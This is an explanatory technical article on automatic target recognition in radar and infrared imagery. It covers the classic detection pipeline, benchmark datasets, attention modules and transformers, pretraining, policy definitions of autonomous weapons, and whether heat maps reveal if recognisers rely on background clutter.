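# Attention mechanisms in automatic target recognition and how they fail

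## What does an automatic target recognition system do?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as tank, truck or ship. Armed forces use it to search radar and camera images for vehicles, aircraft and vessels, and to help some munitions find their targets. Civilian agencies can use the same methods to monitor shipping and fisheries. Its core is the recogniser, the trained model that detects or classifies objects. Many recent recognisers use attention, a learned computation that gives some parts of an image more weight than others, depending on the image's content. Armed forces rarely disclose how their fielded systems work, so most public knowledge comes from academic models and a few openly released radar datasets.

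### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records the light that objects reflect. Its pictures are sharp and familiar, but it fails in darkness, cloud and smoke. A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it works at night and shows a warm engine against cool ground. However, a tank looks different after an hour of driving than after a night in the open, and thick cloud also blocks the camera's view.

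Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates a scene with its own pulses, sent from an antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite. A computer combines the echoes received along the flight path into one image, as sharp as a far larger antenna would produce. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes a complete recognition system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, had built around such a radar. The radar worked at any hour, fog and cloud did not degrade its images, and it could search large areas from a long distance. It resolved details about a foot across, and its images showed the flagpole on a golf green.

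However, a SAR image looks little like a photograph. It is grainy, tall objects appear to lean towards the radar, and a vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright points. Most of a vehicle's smooth metal deflects the beam away from the antenna. The bright points come from parts that reflect the beam straight back, such as a plate that squarely faces the radar or the corner between a turret and the deck below it. When the vehicle turns slightly, the plate goes dark and another corner lights up.

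Echoes also interfere with one another. Two reflectors 15 centimetres apart, side by side as the radar faces them, share a pixel in an image with 30-centimetre resolution. At a wavelength of three centimetres, a turn of about three degrees, which a person comparing two photographs would barely notice, can change their echoes from reinforcing each other to cancelling out. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists viewing angle among the field's central difficulties because small changes in it can alter which points dominate the image. Images of the same vehicle then differ more from each other, and different vehicles become harder to tell apart.

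### From radar image to labelled target

The Lincoln Laboratory system had three stages, and later systems kept much of its structure. Suppose its radar has imaged countryside where a howitzer stands near trees and a farmhouse.

The first stage, pre-screening, looks for anything unusually bright. To save computing time it works at a coarse resolution of one metre. For each pixel it takes the brightness *x*, estimates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the surrounding clutter (everything that is not the target), and flags the pixel if

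(*x* − *μ*) / *σ* > *K*

where *K* is a fixed threshold. The clutter estimate comes from 80 cells that form a frame around the pixel, with a gap in between so that a vehicle's own bright parts do not inflate it. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, because under idealised clutter statistics a given *K* always produces the same rate of false alarms. Real high-resolution clutter does not follow those statistics, as Novak and colleagues acknowledged, but the test still worked well enough to be useful. The software groups neighbouring flagged pixels and cuts out a square 120 feet on a side around each group. The howitzer, several trees and the farmhouse all get through.

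The next stage, discrimination, uses the full-resolution image. The software slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over each square until it holds as much radar energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. It then measures how much the brightness varies, how tightly the brightest pixels cluster, and what share of the energy the brightest 5% of pixels contain. Trees and buildings differ clearly in clustering. In one image, the 50 brightest pixels of a tree were so scattered that covering them took 41 boxes of two by two pixels, while those of a house roof took 21. The software combines the measurements into a single score for how much the object differs from a typical target, and discards objects that differ too much. A companion article, *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka), examined fifteen candidate features for this stage,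 all designed by people.

The trees are now gone, but the farmhouse is probably still there, because buildings concentrate their echoes much as vehicles do. The classification stage has to reject it. The classifier compares each remaining object with stored templates of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. If no template correlates with the object at 0.7 or better, the object counts as clutter. Otherwise it gets the label of the best match. Each vehicle needed 72 templates, one for every five degrees of rotation, because a radar signature changes quickly as the vehicle turns.

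Novak and colleagues ran the system on five square kilometres of clutter and on 339 target images. Pre-screening left about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, discrimination cut that to 3, and classification cut it to 0.3. Of the vehicles under radar camouflage, 82% remained after the first stage, 75% after the second and 70% after the third. The classifier named the correct type for 85% of those that remained, so the system found and correctly labelled roughly six in ten camouflaged vehicles. Every uncamouflaged vehicle passed all three stages, but the team had set the thresholds on those same vehicles, so this result doesn't show how the system would perform on new ones. The final false alarm rate is also uncertain, because 0.3 per square kilometre over five square kilometres amounts to only one or two false alarms.

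Terminology has shifted since then. Older papers often used "detection" for pre-screening alone. Zhou and colleagues use it for everything up to the point where the system has a list of probable targets, and "classification" for naming them. Some modern neural networks do both. Many academic experiments begin with ready-made chips, small images that each show one candidate object, so the recogniser never has to search a landscape and often never has to reject a non-target such as a farmhouse.

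### Counting the errors

Each stage of the pipeline trades missed targets against false alarms, and a single number cannot measure both. The usual measures start from four counts: true positives (targets the system reports), false negatives (targets it misses), false positives (reports where there is no target) and true negatives (clutter it ignores).

- **Detection rate**, also called recall, is true positives divided by all real targets.
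- **False alarm rate** is false positives divided by all clutter objects. In a wide search nobody can say how many separate pieces of clutter a landscape contains, so engineers often give false alarms per square kilometre.
- **Precision** is true positives divided by all reports.
- **Accuracy** is correct decisions divided by all decisions. On a set of vehicle chips it is simply the share that get the right label.

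Precision depends on how common targets are. Suppose the Lincoln Laboratory system searched 100 square kilometres that held ten camouflaged vehicles. At its measured rates, it would detect seven of them and raise 30 false alarms, a precision of 19%. With 100 vehicles in the same area, the same software would have a precision of 70%. Accuracy can be even more misleading. If one patch of ground in a thousand contains a vehicle, a system that never reports anything is 99.9% accurate. Researchers now often report average precision for detectors, which averages precision over different levels of recall.

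### From statistics to transformers

The first researchers studied the physics of radar echoes and built statistical models of clutter, which led to the CFAR test. From 1978, Seasat-A, the first satellite to carry a SAR, gave them more measured data. In the 1990s and 2000s, engineers designed features by hand to describe a target's bright points, texture or outline, and passed them to general-purpose classifiers. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the whole image, took over in the 2010s because they learned their features directly from the data. Designers soon added attention modules to them. Zhou and colleagues report that vision transformers came into use in the 2020s. These networks split an image into patches and pass information between them. Some researchers now also build knowledge of radar physics into their models.

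### Two benchmarks

Learned features depend on training data, and for three decades most of that data came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that the US military research agency DARPA released in the mid-1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, and presents a larger dataset built at China's National University of Defense Technology to replace it.

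| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Images | 14,557 | 194,324 |
| Scenes | Grassland | City, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Azimuth angles | Full circle | Full circle, in steps of 5° (city) or 30° (elsewhere) |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12–0.15 m |
| Position in the chip | Centred | Random offset |

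The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, measured from the horizontal. The azimuth angle is the direction from which the radar images the vehicle, such as the front, side or rear. MSTAR's coverage is thinner than it appears in the table, because most of its public images come from one location and from depression angles of 15° and 17°, and some vehicles are missing at the steeper angles.

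ATRNet-STAR's image count includes each view in two coordinate systems, with about 97,000 images in each. It also counts each view separately in four polarisations (combinations of the orientation of the waves the radar sends and receives). In one coordinate system and one polarisation, the form closest to MSTAR, the dataset has about 24,000 images. Its main advantage over MSTAR is variety. A drone imaged the vehicles among buildings and under trees, where other objects hide part of the target or add their own echoes. However, the woodland and bare-soil scenes contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types.

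Researchers use these datasets in two different ways. Under *standard operating conditions*, the test images resemble the training images. The usual MSTAR test trains on images taken at 17° and tests on images taken at 15°, and recent recognisers score nearly 99% on it. For one of their standard tests, Liu and colleagues split all their images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Such a split can put one polarisation of a view in the training set and another in the test set.

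Under *extended operating conditions*, the test data differ from the training data in some important way. In one ATRNet-STAR test, the recogniser is trained on open sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. In another, it is trained at a depression angle of 15° and tested at 30°, 45° and 60°. In a third, it is trained on only one sixth of the azimuth angles and tested on the rest. Further tests change the radar's frequency band or polarisation. These tests are closer to military use, where an opponent chooses where to park and the flight path determines the viewing angle.

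### Who selects the target

How much a recognition error matters depends on how the output is used. In the most cautious arrangement, a person reads it. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes SAIP, a system that paired detection and recognition algorithms with human image analysts. A false alarm in such a system wastes the analyst's time, but a missed vehicle may be worse, since an analyst who relies on the software's list may never look at that part of the image.

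A recogniser can also be built into a munition to guide it to a target that a person has chosen. Gray (2023), in *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a briefing from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared this job with recognition on reusable fire-control platforms. The munition is expendable, so it has cheap sensors and a weak processor. It has seconds to minutes to find its target, while the larger platform has minutes or more.

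In the remaining arrangement, the recogniser's output determines what the weapon attacks. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and abort. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. So a munition ordered to attack any tank of a given model that it finds in an area is selecting its own target, however good its recogniser is.

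Gray classed much munition-based target recognition as semi-autonomous, in the group of homing munitions that lock on after launch. The directive counts these munitions as semi-autonomous if tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator therefore selects targets partly by choosing where and when to fire.

The category also depends on more than hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

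Just Security describes a case that is hard to categorise under the 2023 wording. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. A recogniser trained on vehicle types can identify an object as a tank, but the type alone doesn't show whether it is one of the tanks the commander chose.

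## How does attention work inside a target recogniser, and what does it gain?

Papers on target recognition use "attention" for two different computations. Feature reweighting multiplies the features inside a convolutional network by factors between 0 and 1, so that some count for more in the final decision. Self-attention, the basis of vision transformers, passes information between the patches of an image. The two names are often mixed up. For example, *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) tested three reweighting modules and no transformer.

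### Reweighting a convolutional network's features

A convolutional network turns a chip into a stack of feature maps, or channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. One might respond to isolated bright points and another to the texture of grass. After training, an ordinary network combines its channels the same way for every image.

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) introduced a small block that adjusts the channels to suit each image. The "squeeze" step averages each channel *U* over its whole height *H* and width *W*, which leaves one number per channel:

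*z_c* = (1 / *HW*) Σ_i Σ_j *U_c*(*i*, *j*)

The "excitation" step passes these averages through two small layers with learned weights *W*₁ and *W*₂:

*s* = σ(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁ *z*))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies every value in channel *c* by *s_c*. If the grass channel gets a weight of 0.2 and the bright-point channel 0.9, the grass responses shrink to a fifth of their size and the bright-point responses stay almost the same.

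Each channel's weight is the same at every position, as the formulas in *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) show. The block can therefore favour one kind of pattern over another, but it can't favour the vehicle over the field beside it. It also averages each channel over the whole chip. A tank fills only a few per cent of a typical MSTAR chip, so the clutter around it strongly affects which channels the block gives the most weight.

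Efficient channel attention (ECA), a smaller variant, replaces the two layers with a short filter that slides along the list of channel averages. For 512 channels, the filter has five weights, while the two layers have 32,768 if the first shrinks the list by a factor of 16.

*CBAM* (2018), short for convolutional block attention module, added a weight for each position. Its channel step resembles squeeze-and-excitation, but it uses the maximum of each channel as well as the average:

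*M_c* = σ(MLP(*F*_avg) + MLP(*F*_max))

Here MLP is the same pair of small layers, applied to both lists. The maximum should be useful in radar, where a single bright corner may barely change a channel's average. After multiplying the channels by *M_c*, the module starts its spatial step. At each position it takes the average and the maximum across all channels, stacks the two resulting maps, and runs a convolution over them:

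*M_s* = σ(Conv([*F*_avg; *F*_max]))

This gives each position one weight, which multiplies all channels there. The module can now suppress the field and keep the vehicle. However, the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) points out that a convolution covers only a limited neighbourhood, so distant parts of the image may not affect the weight at a given position.

### What reweighting gained on MSTAR

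Fein-Ashley and colleagues inserted each module into ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers. They trained on 2,747 MSTAR chips, tested on 2,425, and ran every version three times. They then repeated the measurement with slight random noise added to every pixel. These are the average accuracies:

| Network | Original images | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.26% | 95.33% |
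| ResNet-18 with ECA | 97.30% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-18 with squeeze-and-excitation | 97.45% | 96.07% |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 97.66% | 96.63% |

On the original images, CBAM's gain of 0.40 percentage points is about ten more correctly classified chips out of 2,425, while ECA's gain is one chip. The worst CBAM run (97.52%) beat the best run without attention (97.45%), which suggests that the improvement is real, but three runs is a small sample and the two scores differ by only about two chips.

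The result under noise is more impressive. CBAM gained 1.30 points, or about 32 chips, and removed more than a quarter of the plain network's errors. But the added noise was only a rough substitute for the speckle in radar images. Speckle is multiplicative, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *SARATR-X*, so its fluctuations are largest where the echo is strongest, often on the vehicle itself. The experiment also used MSTAR's usual test, with its similar scenes and angles. Fein-Ashley and colleagues published heat maps in which the networks with attention respond to more of the vehicle, but such maps may not show what a network uses.

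Designers also put attention modules into detectors for very small targets. *RSTNet* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) modifies YOLOv8, a fast convolutional detector, to find ships that cover only a few radar pixels. Detectors shrink their feature maps from layer to layer to save computation, which can erase such small ships. RSTNet therefore adds a module that computes features over patches of two sizes, in parallel with ordinary convolutions, and then applies attention to the combined result. On SSDD, a public set of radar ship images, it reached 97.0% precision and 95.1% recall, better than the original YOLOv8. The comparison doesn't show how much attention contributed, because RSTNet also added a denoising block and used a different measure of box error.

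Infrared images pose a similar problem, since a distant vehicle or aircraft may be a faint spot a few pixels wide. Zhao and colleagues describe an infrared network that pools features over the whole image to produce an attention map, corrects the map, and combines it with features computed at several resolutions.

### Self-attention between tokens

*DenSe-AdViT* (Zhang and Cao, 2025), a vision transformer that detects radar targets in crowded scenes, cuts images of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a token, a vector that represents the patch. It then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, which the network would otherwise have no record of.

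Each self-attention layer computes three new vectors from every token, using three learned matrices. A token's *query* determines which other tokens will influence it. Its *key* is what other tokens' queries are compared with. Its *value* is the information it passes on. If the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the layer computes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

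where *d* is the length of a query or key. The product *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and a score is high when a query and a key point in similar directions. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that each token's weights add up to 1.

Suppose that, after division by √*d*, one token's query has a score of 2 with a target token and scores of 1 and 0 with two clutter tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer's output for that token is 0.67 times the target's value vector plus 0.24 and 0.09 times those of the clutter tokens, so about a third of the weight still goes to clutter.

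The target's share of the weight falls as clutter increases. A chip of 128 by 128 pixels has 64 patches of this size. If one target token scored 2 and the other 63 tokens scored 0, the target would receive about 10% of the weight. It would need a score of about 4.8 to get back to two thirds, so training has to produce queries and keys that separate target from clutter by a wide margin.

Each score is a sum of *d* products, so its typical size grows with √*d*. Dividing by √*d* cancels this growth. If the scores were very large, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token, and small changes to the matrices would have almost no effect, which would make training difficult.

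A transformer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It adds their combined result to the original token, passes the sum through a small network, and repeats the process in the next layer. Zhang and Cao used eight heads and twelve layers. For classification, a final layer turns the processed tokens into a score for each class.

Self-attention can bring information to a position from anywhere in the image, whereas CBAM can only strengthen or weaken the features already there. This suits radar images, where a vehicle appears as scattered bright points. A token that covers one bright corner can take in information about another corner several metres away within a single layer, but small convolutional filters need several layers to span the same distance. CBAM can also give every position a weight close to 1, while the softmax weights in self-attention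 must sum to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

Attention's main drawback is computing time, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A set of 64 tokens has 4,096 pairs, and a set of 1,024 has more than a million. *SAMBA* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radar image cut into a 79 by 79 grid of overlapping patches, which produces about 39 million pairs in every layer. Sharper radars make this worse because they produce more pixels for the same area of ground.

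### From tokens to boxes

A classifier outputs one label per chip, but a detector must output a list of boxes without knowing in advance how many targets there are. Older detectors propose thousands of overlapping boxes and then delete duplicates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the detection transformer, or DETR, which predicts the whole list at once.

DETR first runs a convolutional network over the image and refines the resulting features with self-attention. It then uses a fixed number of *object queries*, learned vectors that *MDETR* (2021) compares to slots for the model to fill. The decoder typically has six layers, each with two steps, as *DETRDistill* (2022) explains. Self-attention lets the object queries exchange information, which helps prevent two of them from detecting the same vehicle. Cross-attention then applies the formula above, with queries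 from the object queries and keys and values from the image, so each object query collects features from the places that score highest. At the end, each object query yields a class and a box, or the label "no object".

During training, the software matches each target to the slot that should have found it. It scores every possible pairing by the errors in class and box, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total. If an image contains two trucks and the model has 100 slots, two slots learn from the trucks and the other 98 learn to output "no object". A second box on the same truck therefore counts as an error, so DETR needs no separate step to remove duplicates, but it can't report more targets than it has slots.

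DETR matched a well-tuned convolutional detector, Faster R-CNN, on a standard set of everyday photographs. However, the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) lists slow training and poor results on small objects among its weaknesses, and most targets in radar images are small. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that the original DETR has a mean average precision of 31.8% on SARDet-100K, a large collection of radar images of ships, aircraft, cars and other objects. Deformable DETR, which restricts each query to a few sampled positions at several image scales, reaches 50.0%, and a detector based on the convolutional network ConvNeXt reaches 55.1%. In *Beyond Hungarian*, Qiu, Li and Long (2026) replaced DETR's matching algorithm with a further cross-attention step that learns which slot belongs to which object, and cut the time spent on matching by more than half.

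Other detectors use a transformer to compute the features and an older method to draw the boxes. Zhang and Cao tested several on SIVED, a set of radar images with many closely parked vehicles. Oriented R-CNN, a convolutional detector, found the most vehicles, with a recall of 98.1%, but it raised more false alarms, and its mean average precision was 90.2%. ViTDet, a transformer, had a recall of 97.1% and a mean average precision of 91.3%. Zhang and Cao's own design, which used convolutional features to steer a transformer towards crowded areas, had a recall of 97.8% and a mean average precision of 92.5%. Recall differed by at most 1 point among these three detectors and mean average precision by at most 2.3, so the choice of architecture only slightly changed the balance between missed targets and false alarms.

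### Learning from hidden patches

Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks because their design has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Labelled radar images are scarce because labelling them requires an expert. To work around this shortage, Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology trained their model, SARATR-X, on unlabelled images first.

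In masked-image pretraining, the software hides a large share of an image's patches, the network processes the visible ones, and a small decoder predicts what the hidden ones contain. To predict the hidden middle of a ship from its bow and stern, the network needs features that capture how the parts of a ship fit together. Engineers then discard the decoder and train the network on a much smaller labelled set.

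Li and colleagues adapted this to radar in three ways. They used HiViT, a vision transformer that starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, so that small targets don't disappear inside a single token. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and continued training it on about 187,000 radar images from 14 public datasets. They also had the network predict a map of edges instead of raw pixels, because reproducing raw pixels would mean reproducing speckle.

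The software computes this map from ratios. For each pixel it averages the brightness in two areas on opposite sides, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and takes log(*M*₁ / *M*₂). It does this horizontally (*G*_H) and vertically (*G*_V) and combines the two into an edge strength:

*G* = √(*G*_H² + *G*_V²)

If the averages are 200 and 100, their ratio is 2. In a part of the image ten times dimmer, they would be 20 and 10. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would drop from 100 to 10. Because speckle scales with brightness, differences produce many false edges on strongly reflecting metal, and ratios produce fewer. The software repeats the calculation with three window sizes to suit targets of different sizes.

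To compare designs, Li and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on top, using five labelled images for each of 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft. Wang and colleagues later ran the same test on SAMBA, which has no self-attention. Its Mamba-based design scans the tokens in sequence, forwards and backwards, and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The table gives accuracy after masked pretraining to predict ordinary pixels.

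| Network | Parameters | Photographs only | Radar only | Photographs, then radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 (convolutional) | 89 million | 47.2% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| ViT (self-attention) | 86 million | 50.7% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| HiViT (self-attention) | 66 million | 53.0% | 64.9% | 71.5% |
| Mamba (no self-attention) | 27 million | 61.9% | 66.9% | 72.9% |

With the same two-stage pretraining, both transformers beat the convolutional network by more than ten points, which is some of the best evidence that self-attention helps in radar recognition. But Mamba did slightly better than HiViT with fewer than half the parameters, so self-attention isn't necessary for this advantage. With 20 labelled images per class, however, HiViT beat Mamba by 84.0% to 82.1%.

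Changes to the pretraining task had effects of a similar size. Predicting edges instead of pixels raised HiViT from 64.9% to 76.0% with radar images alone. Adding an earlier stage of pretraining on photographs raised it only to 76.5%, so the switch to edges accounts for most of SARATR-X's improvement. Wang and colleagues improved their result from 72.9% to 80.6% by changing which patches they hid. Much of what random masking hides is empty background, so they concentrated the masking around strong reflectors.

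All of these figures are less reliable because the radar images used for pretraining included MSTAR, which also supplied some of the 25 test classes. Pretraining used no labels, but it probably included some of the test images.

### Comparing networks on ATRNet-STAR

ATRNet-STAR allows a larger comparison. In the standard test with 40 vehicle types, Liu and colleagues trained on 68,091 images and tested on 29,284, using the random split that makes the two sets so similar.

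| Network | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 76.4% |
| HiViT | Transformer | 86.8% |
| HDANet | Convolutional, with attention | 89.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 90.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 91.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 96.0% |
| SARATR-X | Transformer (HiViT), pretrained on radar | 96.4% |

One transformer ranked first, but two others ranked last, below a ResNet-18 with no attention. HDANet, a radar network from the same laboratory with a refined attention mechanism, also ranked below the ResNet-18. We can't tell from these results whether self-attention is better than convolution, because the networks differ in several other ways.

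Pretraining is the most obvious of them. SARATR-X and HiViT share an architecture, so the 9.6-point gap between them must come from how they were trained. ConvNeXt finished only 0.4 points behind SARATR-X, a difference of about 117 test images. Liu and colleagues didn't include a ConvNeXt pretrained on radar, which might well have come first.

The training also differed. Liu and colleagues froze some of the transformers' lower layers because the models overfitted when every layer was trained. That may have been the best way to train them on this dataset, but it also stopped those layers from adapting to radar. A ViT whose lower layers still suit photographs is at a disadvantage that has little to do with self-attention. The networks also differ in size, patch size and age. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from the 2020s that borrows many ideas from transformers, beat the older ResNets by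 more than four points.

A fair test would change only the attention and hold the pretraining images, labelled images, frozen layers and tuning effort constant. Fein-Ashley and colleagues came closest, and found a gain of less than half a point on clean images. The ranking also depends on the conditions. The plain ViT moves from last place to first when the viewing direction changes.

### Adding radar physics and language

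A standard transformer divides a chip into equal squares, most of which contain only ground. *SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies attention to the reflectors instead. The software first fits a physical model that describes the radar echo as the sum of a limited number of scattering centres. Each centre has seven parameters, including its strength, length, orientation and position. One parameter, which depends on the reflector's shape, can take only a few values. The network treats it as a category, because treating it as an ordinary number would imply that some shapes are "larger" than others.

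The scattering centres become the nodes of a graph. The link between centres *i* and *j*, at positions *p_i* and *p_j*, has the weight

*ω_ij* = exp(−‖*p_i* − *p_j*‖² / 2*σ*²)

which is close to 1 for neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by *σ*. The network then applies the usual attention formula to the nodes, but each query also includes information about the link. Two centres can therefore influence each other according to both what they are and how far apart they are. Clutter has less chance to enter the calculation, provided that the first step picks out the right reflectors. The approach also needs the phase of the echo, which many public datasets leave out.

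Vision-language models connect radar images to text. In SARVLM, one transformer turns each image into a vector and another does the same for each caption. Training uses the same softmax function as attention to increase the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. SARVLM can then classify a chip without labelled examples by comparing its vector with those of sentences such as "a SAR image of a T-72" and picking the closest.

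Ma and colleagues trained SARVLM on about 280,000 images with 1.4 million captions. Software wrote most of the captions by inserting existing labels and positions into templates, and a language model varied the wording. The captions therefore add little information to the labels. With its image network frozen and a simple classifier trained on top, SARVLM scored 86.55% on MSTAR. A similar model trained on ordinary photographs and captions scored 79.54%, and the fully trained ResNet-18 had reached 97.26% on a test of the same size. Unlike Li and colleagues, they removed MSTAR and two related datasets from the pretraining for this test. When SARVLM was given no labelled examples, its five best guesses included the correct vehicle 60.45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

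*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model that can read images with a library of labelled radar chips. For each new chip, the system retrieves the five most similar examples and adds them and their vehicle types to the model's input. Self-attention then runs over the new chip, the retrieved material and the question together. An analyst can also inspect the retrieved chips, which helps when the answer looks doubtful.

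Retrieval raised accuracy on MSTAR from 99.04% to 99.24%, or about 14 more chips correct out of 7,000. Ramirez and colleagues split the chips at random, using half for the library and training and half for testing. Many test chips therefore had a match in the library that showed the same vehicle from almost the same direction. Even so, the most similar library chip showed the right vehicle type only 78% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from the trained model.

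The system also answered questions about each vehicle's size. Retrieval cut the average error in length from 10 to 8 centimetres. The average error in height was 80 centimetres even with retrieval, compared with 44 centimetres for random guesses weighted by how common each type was. The model had named the vehicle type correctly in more than 99% of cases, and each type has a fixed height that anyone can look up.

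## Does the recogniser use the target or its surroundings?

A benchmark score measures how often a recogniser names the right vehicle, but not which part of the image led to the answer. If every tank in a dataset stood on wet grass and every truck on dry grass, a network could separate them by the grass alone. A learned link between a target's surroundings and its class is called a background shortcut. It raises the score on test images from the same field but stops working when the tanks are on different ground.

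Fein-Ashley and colleagues argue that ordinary networks tend to learn from background noise, and that attention modules correct this by steering them towards the vehicle and its shadow. Their evidence is small gains in accuracy and heat maps for four MSTAR chips. In these maps, the plain ResNet-18 responds to parts of the vehicle and to areas outside it. The versions with attention respond to the whole vehicle and a little clutter, and the one with CBAM responds to the least clutter. Yet the plain network was almost as accurate as the one with CBAM, so either it recognised many vehicles by their surroundings or its heat maps don't show what it used.

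### Three kinds of heat map

Fein-Ashley and colleagues made their maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). The software takes the network's score *y* for one class and calculates how much that score would change if each value in a late layer's feature maps rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over all *Z* positions gives each channel *A_k* a weight:

*α_k* = (1 / *Z*) Σ_i Σ_j ∂*y* / ∂*A_k*(*i*, *j*)

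The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σ_k *α_k* *A_k*)

A position on the map is bright if channels that favour the class respond strongly there. The map is coarse. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 reduces a chip of 128 by 128 pixels to a 4 by 4 grid, so each cell spans about 6.5 metres of an MSTAR scene, nearly the length of a tank's hull. A cell on the vehicle therefore also covers the ground beside it. The smooth contours in published maps come from interpolation between cells.

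Vision transformers provide a more direct map through their own attention weights. Many of them add a class token, a learned vector that starts with no information from the image and collects it from the patches. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights that the class token gives to each patch, usually in the last layer, and arranges them on the image grid. It combines the maps from the different heads by keeping the highest value at each position. Unlike Grad-CAM, these raw weights don't refer to any class, so the map is the same whether an analyst asks why the answer was "tank" or why it wasn't "truck". They also describe only one layer, and by the last layer the token for a patch of grass may contain information about the vehicle next to it.

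Attention rollout tries to follow this mixing through the whole network. For each layer, the software averages the heads' weights into one matrix *A*, adds the identity matrix *I* because every token also keeps its own content, and halves the sum. It then multiplies the matrices of all *N* layers:

*R* = ½(*A_N* + *I*) × … × ½(*A*₁ + *I*)

The class token's row in *R* estimates how much each original patch contributed to that token. But rollout leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers, so a patch can have a high weight in *R* even if the information it passes on doesn't affect the answer.

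Heat maps have led to opposite conclusions about whether networks trained on MSTAR rely on clutter. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, describes a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, also used Grad-CAM on a network trained on MSTAR, but concluded that clutter "plays no role". The two networks may have differed, but Grad-CAM can't settle this because it doesn't test how changing the clutter affects the network's output.

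### Do attention weights explain a decision?

The best-known dispute about this comes from research on text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that process a text word by word and then use one attention layer to weight each word. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes the first paper's two main tests and disputes the second test.

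Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention agreed only weakly with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this result convincing. Jain and Wallace then replaced a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and found that the predictions barely changed. They argued that the original weights therefore can't faithfully explain the predictions.

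Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights separately for each text, without finding any network that would produce them. Many sets of weights can give a 179-word film review the same positive or negative score, so the existence of an alternative is unsurprising. An explanation can also be useful even if others are possible.

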